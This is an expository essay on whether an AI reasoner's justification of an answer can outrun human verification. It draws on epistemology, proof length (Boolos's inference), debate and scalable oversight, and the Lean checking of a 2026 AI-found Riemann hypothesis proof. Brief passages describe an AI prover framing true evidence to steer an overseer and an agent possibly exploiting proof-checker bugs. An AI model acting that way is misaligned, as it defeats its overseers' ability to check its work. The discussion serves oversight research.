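# Justification and verification: can a reasoner's ability to justify an answer be separated from humans' ability to check it?

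## Having a justification and being able to check one

People easily confuse justification with verification when they ask whether to trust an answer. A reasoner has a justification when it has grounds that support the answer, which someone could state in a formal language or in ordinary prose. Verification means finding out, with limited time and skill, whether those grounds hold up. The difference matters for overseeing AI systems, which now give people long arguments they could not have produced themselves. A user who cannot follow such an argument still has to decide whether to act on its conclusion.

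Suppose a haulage firm asks a model whether 40 lorries are enough to serve all its customers. The model answers that the firm needs 41 and attaches an argument of 10,000 steps. The answer and every step are correct. The firm's planner has one hour to check the argument. At ten seconds a step, she can check 360 steps, under 4% of the total, and she cannot tell from these whether the other 9,640 hold. The model has a justification, but the planner has no way of knowing that it does. She would be in much the same position if one of the unchecked steps were wrong.

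### Two questions

The justification question is whether a reasoner R, with the resources it has, can produce a justification of an answer A in a system S. The verification question is whether a human H, with a budget B of time and skill, can tell good justifications of A from bad ones, and how often H accepts bad ones and how often H rejects good ones.

We need to name the system because an answer can have a justification in one system and none in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms with rules of inference for generating theorems from them and an algorithm that decides whether any given statement is an axiom. A machine can therefore check each step of a proof. English is a system only in a looser sense, because its speakers mostly agree on what supports what but have no algorithm to settle their disagreements.

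The claim that R can justify an answer has weaker and stronger readings. The weakest is that a justification exists in S. A true answer may lack even that, since Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and a mechanical test for its axioms leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. A stronger reading is that R can find the justification. For example, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed setting of several hundred true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds such a setting in every case. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make the same point about debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. A debater may be unable to find a winning line of argument for the right answer even though one exists.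 A still stronger reading is that R can convey the justification it has found. An experienced nurse may call the doctor in response to a real pattern in a patient's breathing and colour, yet be unable to say what the pattern is.

Verification comes in grades as well. H may check the steps, check that the claim means what people intended, or understand why the claim is true, and succeeding at one does not guarantee succeeding at the others. The planner could check all 10,000 steps, find no fault, and miss that the argument assumes lorries never need servicing. Or she could check both the steps and the assumptions correctly and still not see that the whole difficulty comes from one ferry on Tuesday mornings, which she would need to know before changing the timetable. Procedures for checking proofs take no account of insight or beauty, as Goldreich (2008) notes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*.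 A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis provided a public example of the difference between these grades in November 2026. Software had checked the proof step by step, and two mathematical communities certified both the statement and the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), while Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, described the same proof as almost unreadable.

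The distinction between having a justification and being able to check it goes by several names. Complexity theorists distinguish finding proofs from checking them. Lechner and colleagues separate teaching a model to compute the right answer from checking that it does so. In AI safety, the verification question is usually called scalable oversight, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes as supervising systems whose tasks are "too complex for direct human understanding and verification". An online post, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, discusses HCH, an imagined scheme in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of the same scheme. The post's author thinks that reasoning spelled out in words is enough to verify the results of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions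 that led to them.

### Being justified and justifying

Philosophers drew a version of this distinction before AI researchers did. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, Alston (1985) separated being justified in a belief, which is a state, from justifying the belief, which is an activity. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, though she has done nothing to show that it is there or that her belief is justified. Alston argues that most perceptual knowledge involves no activity of justifying, so if justification required that activity, it could not be a necessary condition of knowledge. In a note, he also rejects the weaker proposal that a person must be *capable* of justifying what she believes, because he thinks most people could not justify any of their perceptual beliefs if asked.

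Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, defends the proposal that Alston rejected. He starts from a man who insists on a surprising claim, offers reasons that plainly fail to support it, and has no reply when someone points this out. Leite thinks the man should give up the belief or find better reasons. On Alston's picture, the man's failure does not settle whether his belief is justified, because it may rest on a better ground that he has failed to report, and he could take comfort in that. Leite calls this picture the Spectatorial Conception, because it leaves people as onlookers who can only find out whether their own beliefs are justified. He objects that it misdescribes what it is to hold a belief for a reason (philosophers call the link between belief and reason the basing relation). When someone asks a person for her reasons, she usually considers what supports the claim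 and commits herself to it, rather than inspecting her own psychology and reporting what she finds. Leite compares a successful justification to achieving checkmate, as opposed to announcing that one has won.

Leite interprets the required ability broadly. A person keeps it while tired or flustered, just as a sprinter with a sore toe keeps the ability to run a fast mile. It doesn't require eloquence. An inarticulate mechanic who thinks the fuel pump is failing can justify that belief by tapping something with a screwdriver and saying "Listen to that". In the right setting, "I see that it is so" is enough, which considerably weakens Alston's worry about perception. Small children and dogs do lack the ability, but Leite accepts that this kind of appraisal doesn't apply to them at all, so he doesn't count them as unjustified.

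Leite also distinguishes the ability to justify a belief from the ability to convince an audience, which may be the paper's most useful point for the oversight of AI. A stubborn or confused audience may reject good reasons, and a persuasive speaker may win acceptance for bad ones, so success in justifying a belief depends on whether the reasons really support it. So even though Leite ties being justified to the activity of justifying, a listener's verdict does not determine whether a belief is justified. Some philosophers do make success relative to what a social group accepts or would accept. On their accounts, justification and verification begin to merge, at least when the group does the checking.

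The standard objection to any view like Leite's is that it leads to a regress, because if every belief needs a reason, and that reason needs another, the demand seems never to end. Leite answers that a person must be able to justify each of her beliefs, but need not be able to justify all of them at once, and need not already hold each one on the basis of some reason. Perrine, in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, grants that this stops the regress in the simplest case, then presents a harder one. Selina has three beliefs, p, q and r, each a good reason for the other two. After reflecting, she bases p on q and then q on r. Now she needs a reason for r, but the only candidates are p and q, and using either would be circular. Starting with ten such beliefs instead of three would only delay the problem.

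Leite could reply that Selina may stop at q if there is no reason to doubt it. Perrine answers that being entitled to stop does not mean being required to stop, and if she goes on, the regress returns. Leite could instead let her defend r by saying that there is no reason to doubt it, defend that claim in the same way, and so on indefinitely. But then an ordinary belief would depend on an endless supply of further beliefs, which is a lot to require.

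The objection does seem to damage Leite's account as a definition of being justified. It does less harm to the more modest idea that a reasoner who can defend an answer has something lacking in one who has equally good grounds but can't state them. Alston's milk-drinker has grounds, while Leite's mechanic has grounds and can also convey them. Neither fact shows how well the mechanic's customer can judge an engine by ear.

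### Four combinations

A reasoner may or may not have a justification, and a human check may succeed or fail, which gives four cases. A check also counts as failing when the checker gives up without reaching a view, which is common.

| | Passes a human check | Fails a human check |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | A shopper adds up a short receipt; a friend adds it again and gets the same total. | A mechanic correctly hears a failing fuel pump; the customer hears only an engine and refuses the repair. |
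| **Not justified** | An investor goes through a fund's neat accounts and finds them consistent; the manager made the figures up. | A pupil guesses an answer and invents the working; the teacher spots the gap. |

The pupil's guess may be right, but justification depends on the support behind an answer, and a lucky guess has none. The two cases where the check and the justification agree give an overseer little trouble. The cases of the mechanic and the fund manager are harder and need different remedies. The customer needs a better ear or a second mechanic, while the investor needs a check with the bank as well as of the books.

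### Different tools for each question

Logic addresses whether a justification exists in a given system, and the theory of computation addresses the resources needed to find one. For AI systems, there is also the question of whether training leads a model to the justification, which Lechner and colleagues argue should be central. They doubt that AI's advantage lies in solving problems too hard for humans to compute, as earlier theory mostly assumed, because no physical computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems. If an AI seems to do so, they suggest, it has probably learned something about which cases tend to occur in the world.

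Their results also show that the ability to justify an answer and the ability to check it can be distinct and still affect each other, because a judge's errors can leave gaps in what the model knows. In their setting, the debaters do not know the judge's standards and have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. For any number d above 1, they construct problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

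The verification question needs both a theory of checking and a good deal of evidence about people. In the theory, a prover makes a claim and offers support for it, and a verifier decides whether to accept it. Goldreich stresses that the verifier distrusts the prover, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. A checking procedure has soundness if it accepts false claims only with a small, bounded probability, whatever the prover does. It has completeness if it accepts true claims from an honest prover with high probability. (Both words have other meanings in logic, but here they describe checking procedures, not arguments.) A useful procedure needs both properties, because it could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every claim or perfect completeness by accepting every claim.

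In the classical theory, the verifier is a program that carries out its checks without mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) replace it with a person who has a limited budget and faces a language model with unlimited computing power. They call their goal verifiability without transparency, meaning that the person decides based on checks, without seeing inside the model. How often she accepts false claims or rejects true ones then depends on her effort, expertise and fatigue, and on the difficulty of each check. Each additional check gives her another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by accident.

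The haulage planner's hour of checking may barely help her tell a correct argument from one with a single wrong step. Suppose she picks her 360 steps at random, always recognises a wrong step when she lands on it, wrongly faults one correct step in 1,000, and rejects the argument at the first fault she finds. She would then accept a fully correct argument about 70% of the time and an argument with one wrong step about 67% of the time. If she took the 28 hours needed to read everything, she would be sure to catch the wrong step, but at the same rate of slips she would also reject almost every correct argument unless she rechecked the steps she had faulted.

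Those rates are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments. Zhang and colleagues take the human error rates as inputs to their theorems, and their own simulations use a second language model as the verifier. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports the kind of work needed, with human judges who have access to an AI that is usually right. In one of its two studies, some participants considered the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it freely. The paper reports that giving such judges useful help is difficult.

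The prover's incentives can also affect humans' ability to check a justification, though not whether one exists. A prover who wants an answer accepted can lie or, more subtly, choose which evidence to show. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when an overseer verifies exactly the right proposition, the prover's framing of true evidence can steer how the overseer interprets it.

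An answer can be justified even if we cannot check it, because our inability to check it is a fact about H and B, while its justification depends on R and S. It may still be prudent for a firm to decline to buy a lorry on the strength of an argument nobody has followed, but the refusal is not evidence about whether the argument is correct. Passing our check supports an answer only to the extent that the check is sound against a prover who may know what the checker tends to miss. With the planner's error rates, her verdict is weak evidence either way. If half of all such arguments were correct to begin with, a pass from her would raise the chance that this one is correct to about 51%, and a fail would lower it to about 48%.

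## Boolos's inference: one page in one system, too long to write down in another

The haulage planner could not read 10,000 steps in an hour, but a computer could have. Some arguments are too long for any person or program to check, and an argument's length can depend on the formal system it is written in. The standard example comes from the logician George Boolos, whose paper *A curious inference* (1987) gives five premises and a conclusion. A patient reader can verify the inference in about a page, but nobody could ever write out its proof in the most widely used system of logic.

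The premises concern an object called 1, an operation s that takes an object and returns the next one, an operation f that takes two objects and returns an object, and a property D.

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For every x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
3. For every n and x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. D holds of 1.
5. For every x, if D holds of x, then D holds of sx.

The conclusion is that D holds of f(ssss1, ssss1).

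The conclusion follows whatever the symbols stand for, but the easiest reading takes 1 as the number one and s as "add one". Then ssss1 is 5, and the conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The function f grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(3, 3) is 16, f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos. A stack of only five twos is a number with 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is far larger than f(4, 4).

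### The long derivation

In first-order logic, the standard system, "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties or sets of objects. The conclusion follows there by plain calculation, as in the small case f(s1, s1), or f(2, 2). Premise 3 turns this into f(1, f(s1, 1)), and premise 1 reduces the inner term to s1. Premise 2 then turns f(1, s1) into ssf(1, 1), which premise 1 reduces to sss1. D holds of 1 by premise 4, and applying premise 5 three times shows that D holds of sss1.

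The same method works for f(ssss1, ssss1), because the rewriting always ends in a finite string of s's followed by a 1. However, f(3, 3) takes 15 uses of premise 5, f(4, 3) takes 65,535, and f(5, 5) takes one fewer than its own value.

A cleverer derivation could save some of this work, for instance by first proving that D passes from x to ssx and then moving up two numbers at a time. Boolos therefore needed a bound that covers every possible shortcut. He used M, a first-order system from a textbook by Benson Mates. *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) reports that Boolos showed any derivation of the conclusion in M contains at least f(4, 4) symbols. A computer reading 10^18 symbols a second since the Big Bang would have read fewer than 10^36 by now. Boolos wrote that no "actual or conceivable creature or device" could write such a derivation down.

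### The short proof

Second-order logic lets "every" and "some" range over sets of objects as well as individual objects. Its comprehension principle is that, for any condition its language can express, there is a set of exactly the objects that meet the condition. Boolos sketched a proof that relies on this principle, and Ketland sets out a version in fourteen lemmas, summarized below.

A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. The set N contains exactly the objects that belong to every inductive set.

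1. N is inductive. The object 1 belongs to every inductive set, and if x belongs to all of them, so does sx.
2. Everything in N has D. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with D form an inductive set, and N lies inside every inductive set.
3. N contains ssss1, since it contains 1 and four applications of s never lead out of it.
4. Call x tame if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Then 1 is tame. By premise 1, f(1, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(1, y) is in N, so is f(1, sy), because premise 2 makes it ssf(1, y). The objects y for which f(1, y) is in N therefore form an inductive set, which must include all of N.
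5. If x is tame, so is sx. By premise 1, f(sx, 1) is s1, which is in N. Now suppose f(sx, y) is in N. By premise 3, f(sx, sy) equals f(x, f(sx, y)), and this is in N because x is tame. Again the suitable y form an inductive set and include all of N.
6. The tame objects therefore form an inductive set, so everything in N is tame, including ssss1. It follows that f(ssss1, ssss1) is in N, and by step 2 it has D.

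The proof uses induction over properties that it defines. To show that something is true of everything in N, one collects the objects it is true of, then checks that the collection contains 1 and that it contains s(x) whenever it contains x. These two checks replace going step by step from 1 to f(5, 5). Because the size of f(5, 5) doesn't matter, the same proof for f(6, 6) needs only one more application of s in step 3.

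First-order logic cannot define N from this vocabulary, because the definition refers to every inductive set. Step 4 fails if we replace N with D and call x tame if f(x, y) has D whenever y has D. D could also hold of objects that can't be reached from 1 by repeating s, and the premises don't determine the values of f for those objects.

Ketland also entered the fourteen lemmas in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks proofs step by step), which quickly verified each one. So a justification exists in both systems, but only the second-order one is short enough for a person or a program to check. An overseer who accepted only complete derivations in M would be safe from false claims of this kind, but she would never accept this true one, even from an honest prover, so her procedure would be sound but incomplete. She would also need reasoning outside the long derivation to believe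 that it exists, because nobody can run the calculation to see that it ends, and the natural proof that it does is an induction much like the one in steps 4 to 6.

### How much a stronger system can save

In 1936, Kurt Gödel had announced a general result about how much shorter proofs can be in a stronger system. He compared systems of arithmetic of increasing order. The first, Peano arithmetic, has axioms for addition and multiplication and allows induction for any property of numbers that its own language can express. Second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's speed-up theorem is that, for any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems of a given system whose shortest proof there is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the shortest proof in the next system up. This holds even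 if g(l) is a stack of l twos, or Boolos's f(l, l).

Gödel measured length in steps and published no proof. According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1952 the version that counts symbols, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved it again in 1971. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps, and showed that the saving can be unbounded. For some fixed number k, there is a family of statements that all have proofs of at most k steps in the stronger system, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them in the weaker one.

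A sentence about its own proofs can give a large saving, and Buss also uses this device. Let G be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If there were such a proof, one could check it inside Peano arithmetic and so prove that G is false, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, and G is true. Peano arithmetic does prove G, since one can go through every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirm that it is not a proof of G. But because G is true, any proof of it in Peano arithmetic has at least 10^100 symbols. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument above that G is true becomes a proof of ordinary length.

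Without the limit of 10^100 symbols, G becomes a sentence that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, though it is true if the system is consistent. This is Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, and adding the sentence as an axiom only creates a new system with an unprovable truth of its own. Some truths that Peano arithmetic cannot prove are not about proofs, including one about Goodstein sequences. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3, subtracts 1 and writes the result in base 3 in the same form. The next step changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, using infinite ordinal numbers, that every such sequence reaches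 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can express this theorem but cannot prove it. The system can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0, if only by calculating every term, but the proof may be too long to write down, as with Boolos's inference.

### What automated provers find

A short proof may exist in a system without being easy to find. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic to properties of properties and beyond. Without help, the programs failed. The researchers then added two definitions but no lemmas. One definition was of "inductive" and the other was of the relation that holds between x and y when f(x, y) is in N. Three programs then found a short proof within the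 300-second limit: E in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. E's proof has 45 inferences and includes a counterpart of step 5. With the two definitions merged into one, E took 0.3 seconds, but none of the other programs solved that version.

The programs fail without the definitions because their designers concentrated on proofs without cuts. A cut is a step that proves an intermediate statement and then uses it. A search that allows cuts could try any statement, so avoiding them lets the search stay close to the formulas already in the problem. But it also rules out some short proofs, including Boolos's. Benzmüller and colleagues think the missing definitions take less ingenuity than they seem to, since a program could routinely add them whenever a problem contains a function defined by induction. They also suggest that machine learning might help. Four years later, Benzmüller,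 Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) report in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that provers still generally do not introduce the definition they need for the short proof, but finish in milliseconds once a person supplies it. Neither result concerns language models, whose training data may well have included the definition.

### The price of the short proof

Anyone who relies on the short proof also relies on the comprehension principle, and therefore on the existence of sets such as N. The long derivation would need no such assumption. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, uses this difference to challenge nominalists, philosophers who deny that numbers and sets exist. They presumably want to agree that Boolos's inference is valid, but Ketland argues that they have no acceptable reason to think so, because the only feasible verification uses the objects they reject.

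Adding axioms can shorten proofs without adding any risk of a false arithmetical conclusion. Ketland mentions ACA0, a second-order extension of Peano arithmetic that proves the same arithmetical statements, some of them with vastly shorter proofs. If ACA0 proved a false statement of arithmetic, Peano arithmetic would prove it too. Full second-order arithmetic, however, proves arithmetical statements that Peano arithmetic cannot, and a person who doubts its axioms cannot settle the doubt within Peano arithmetic. An overseer who asks whether a model can justify an answer, or whether she can check it, therefore has to say which axioms she accepts. If she doesn't accept comprehension, she can't use the short proof to check Boolos's conclusion, much as a lay judge can't check an argument that depends on an expert's concept.

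### Is the example artificial?

Boolos's example uses a function that grows extremely fast, so it may not be typical of real arguments. Ketland gives a more ordinary example. A room contains 100 people, each of whom lives in exactly one of the 99 houses in a street, so at least two of them share a house. Most people find this obvious. Stating it in first-order logic without mentioning numbers requires a separate variable for each person and each house. Ketland estimates that the shortest derivation probably has more than 10^8 symbols, whereas Boolos proved his bound. A person could not work through a derivation of that length, but a program could do so easily, and programs now check machine-written proofs of a million lines.

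Stronger evidence comes from Mathlib, a library of several hundred thousand definitions and theorems for the proof assistant Lean. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) calculated how long each entry would be if one repeatedly replaced every defined term and cited theorem with its full contents until only Lean's basic terms remained. The longest comes to about 10^104 terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One entry of seven words and symbols expands to 10^48 terms. Yet entries that rest on hundreds of layers of earlier definitions are hardly longer on the page than entries that rest on only a few. The researchers compare this to place notation, which lets us write a million with seven digits instead of a million strokes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) takes the same view of human mathematics and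 adds that nested definitions can sometimes shorten proofs by more than an exponential factor.

This answers much of the objection, since it suggests that ordinary mathematicians also depend on concepts to make their arguments short enough to write. But the parallel with Boolos is incomplete. The figure of 10^104 is the length of one proof written out in full, and another proof that uses only the basic terms might be much shorter. Also, introducing an abbreviation doesn't add a new axiom, whereas moving from first-order to second-order logic does.

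Lemmas can also shorten proofs greatly without any new axioms. In an earlier paper, *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984), Boolos described a different inference whose first-order derivation takes a few pages with lemmas and is unimaginably long without them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal 2026) looked for savings on this scale in real proof libraries by calculating how long each proof would be without the intermediate claims made inside it. In rare cases, a Mathlib proof would grow by a factor of 2^300 or more. But about three-quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once, which doesn't shorten the proof, and reusing intermediate claims could halve at most 2.3% of the proofs in any library. Aryal concludes that none of the libraries comes near Boolos's 1984 example. Most of the compression in Mathlib therefore seems to come from layers of shared definitions and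 theorems, and little from intermediate claims within individual proofs.

A proof can be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. Aryal also measured how much of this possible shortening is achieved in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of it and OpenAI's 31%. Part of the gap comes from automated commands that write long stretches of proof, but the figures are still 86% and 55% among proofs that use no such commands. In addition, 40% of the AI-written proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. The extra length hardly affects a program that checks every step, but a person who wants to follow the argument has more to read and fewer useful lemmas to rely on.

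## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, checked before anyone had read it

In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that only computer programs had checked in full. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all those other points have real part 1/2, which implies that the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

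On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of code for the proof assistant Lean. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and he published no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the archive's size as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it and no comments. At the haulage planner's ten seconds a line, a person would need 23 years of 40-hour weeks to read the archive.

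Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. He could easily have produced a huge document with all the details, but he thought it wrong to post something nobody could read, and he could not bear to wait until he had written a proper account. So a complete formal justification existed in Lean, but nobody, including Alpöge, could write one out in English.

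Alpöge wrote in a footnote that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the figure was repeated worldwide. Imperatrice (2026), in *« C'était une blague »*, reports that he apologised three days later and called the number a joke. He also conceded that his code was full of rubbish, but he stood by the proof. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Anyone with a large enough computer could check the proof, but outsiders could not check the page count because Alpöge had not shared the document.

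### How Lean checks a proof

A person could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but formal proofs usually have so many steps that software checks them instead, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that the square of every even number is even is a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. Given 6 and a proof that 6 is even, the function returns a proof that 36 is even. If we give it 7 and the same proof, Lean rejects the inputs because the proof is about 6, not 7. To check a long proof, Lean confirms that all the pieces fit together in this way and that the whole has the type the theorem requires.

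The full process has six steps.

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language, usually with definitions from a library.
2. The author supplies a proof. Few people write out the whole object, or proof term, by hand. They give Lean short commands (tactics), and Lean builds the term from them.
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel, because the kernel checks the finished term and ignores how it came about.
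4. Lean lists the axioms behind the theorem. Anyone can declare a new axiom in a Lean file, and a person who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line. Gaps also show up here, since Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", counts as an axiom.
5. A separate program replays the proof. Lean files can run other code while they compile, and that code could interfere with the check, so the replay takes the compiled files and puts every definition and proof through the kernel again.
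6. Lean exports the proof as plain data with nothing in it to run, and kernels by other programmers check the export.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets us pick an object from any type that has at least one. The third lets us treat related objects as equal, as when we identify 1/2 with 2/4.

Lean's developers think the first three steps are enough for everyday work. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends more for proofs that may be an attempt to mislead, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. It advises checking these with a program called comparator. The user gives comparator a short trusted file, the challenge, which contains the statement without a proof. Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem has exactly this statement, checks the axioms, and runs the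 kernel.

### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) four questions to ask about any Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) matches these questions to the checks that followed.

| Buzzard's question | Who or what answers it |
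|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | People who know both Lean and the mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Lean, on a big enough machine |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A comparison program and the list of axioms |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several independently written kernels |

The second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The third question differs from the second because code can compile but prove a different theorem.

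Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all of Alpöge's files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also records that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The Mathlib library files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definitions there. Lean's kernel rechecked all 175,187 files and rejected nothing. Sutherland then ran two other kernels on the 61.6-gigabyte export, which contains 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations. The nanoda kernel accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

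Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. A third kernel, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached its step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche could not check the export because it didn't support one kind of definition in it. These are failures of completeness, in which a kernel does not accept a correct proof, and they only cause delay. A failure of soundness, in which a kernel accepts an incorrect proof, would have been much worse.

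Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own compilation, axiom list, replay and nanoda check, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports no errors in any of them. The kernels, not Claude, produced the verdicts, although he and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks. Both men published what others need to repeat the checks without Claude, and by 21 November dozens of people had done so, compiling the code and obtaining the same export file.

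That day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on the Lean community blog that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Two organisations that support this work, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement. For the third criterion the communities relied on two separate comparison programs, and for the fourth they listed Lean's own kernel and several others. Maier wrote that on the morning of 22 November Lean's kernels, which are slow on a file of this size, were still checking the full export. The unfinished check mattered little, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every file in the replay.

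The fourth question was a practical concern in 2026. AI models had become good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers that year, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that an AI agent asked to prove a hard theorem would look for such a bug instead. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. A proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will probably fail in another, unless both programmers made the same mistake or the logic that all the kernels implement is flawed. Con-leche and a similar program, con-ron, address the worry about flawed logic, because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming the usual set theory is consistent.

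### Earlier doubts about proof by computer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations and had a computer check them, which nobody could have done by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting such a proof introduces an empirical element into mathematics, because our confidence then depends partly on a machine having worked properly. According to Fukui's history, Georges Gonthier completed a version in 2005 that the kernel of the proof assistant Coq could check. People could then trust a small kernel that many others use for many problems, instead of a program written for one problem.

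Tymoczko's point still holds after that change. Sutherland's verdicts depend on processors and memory chips, and running different kernels on different machines makes a shared error unlikely but not impossible. But careful reading by people is empirical in the same sense, and it has a poor record on long arguments. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, found a mistake in a central lemma of one of his major papers long after the paper was published. Nobody had noticed because readers seldom check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail.

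Human checking stalled badly on the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were "99% certain" but could not check all the computations. Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, a project to formalise the whole proof, which finished in 2014. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day, because Alpöge had supplied it in formal language.

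### Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis?

The kernel establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. Buzzard illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This compiles and looks right, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

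This mistake would be discovered as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose a writer remembers to require positive numbers but puts the "not" in the wrong place, and writes that for every n of at least 3, not all positive a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This is true because the equation fails when a, b and c are all 1. Lean would accept a proof of a line or two, the proof would use only acceptable axioms, and it would pass every independent kernel, but the writer would have shown nothing about Fermat's theorem.

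Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. For every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Since n starts at 0, the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is known to be zero at those points, so the statement would be false without that condition.

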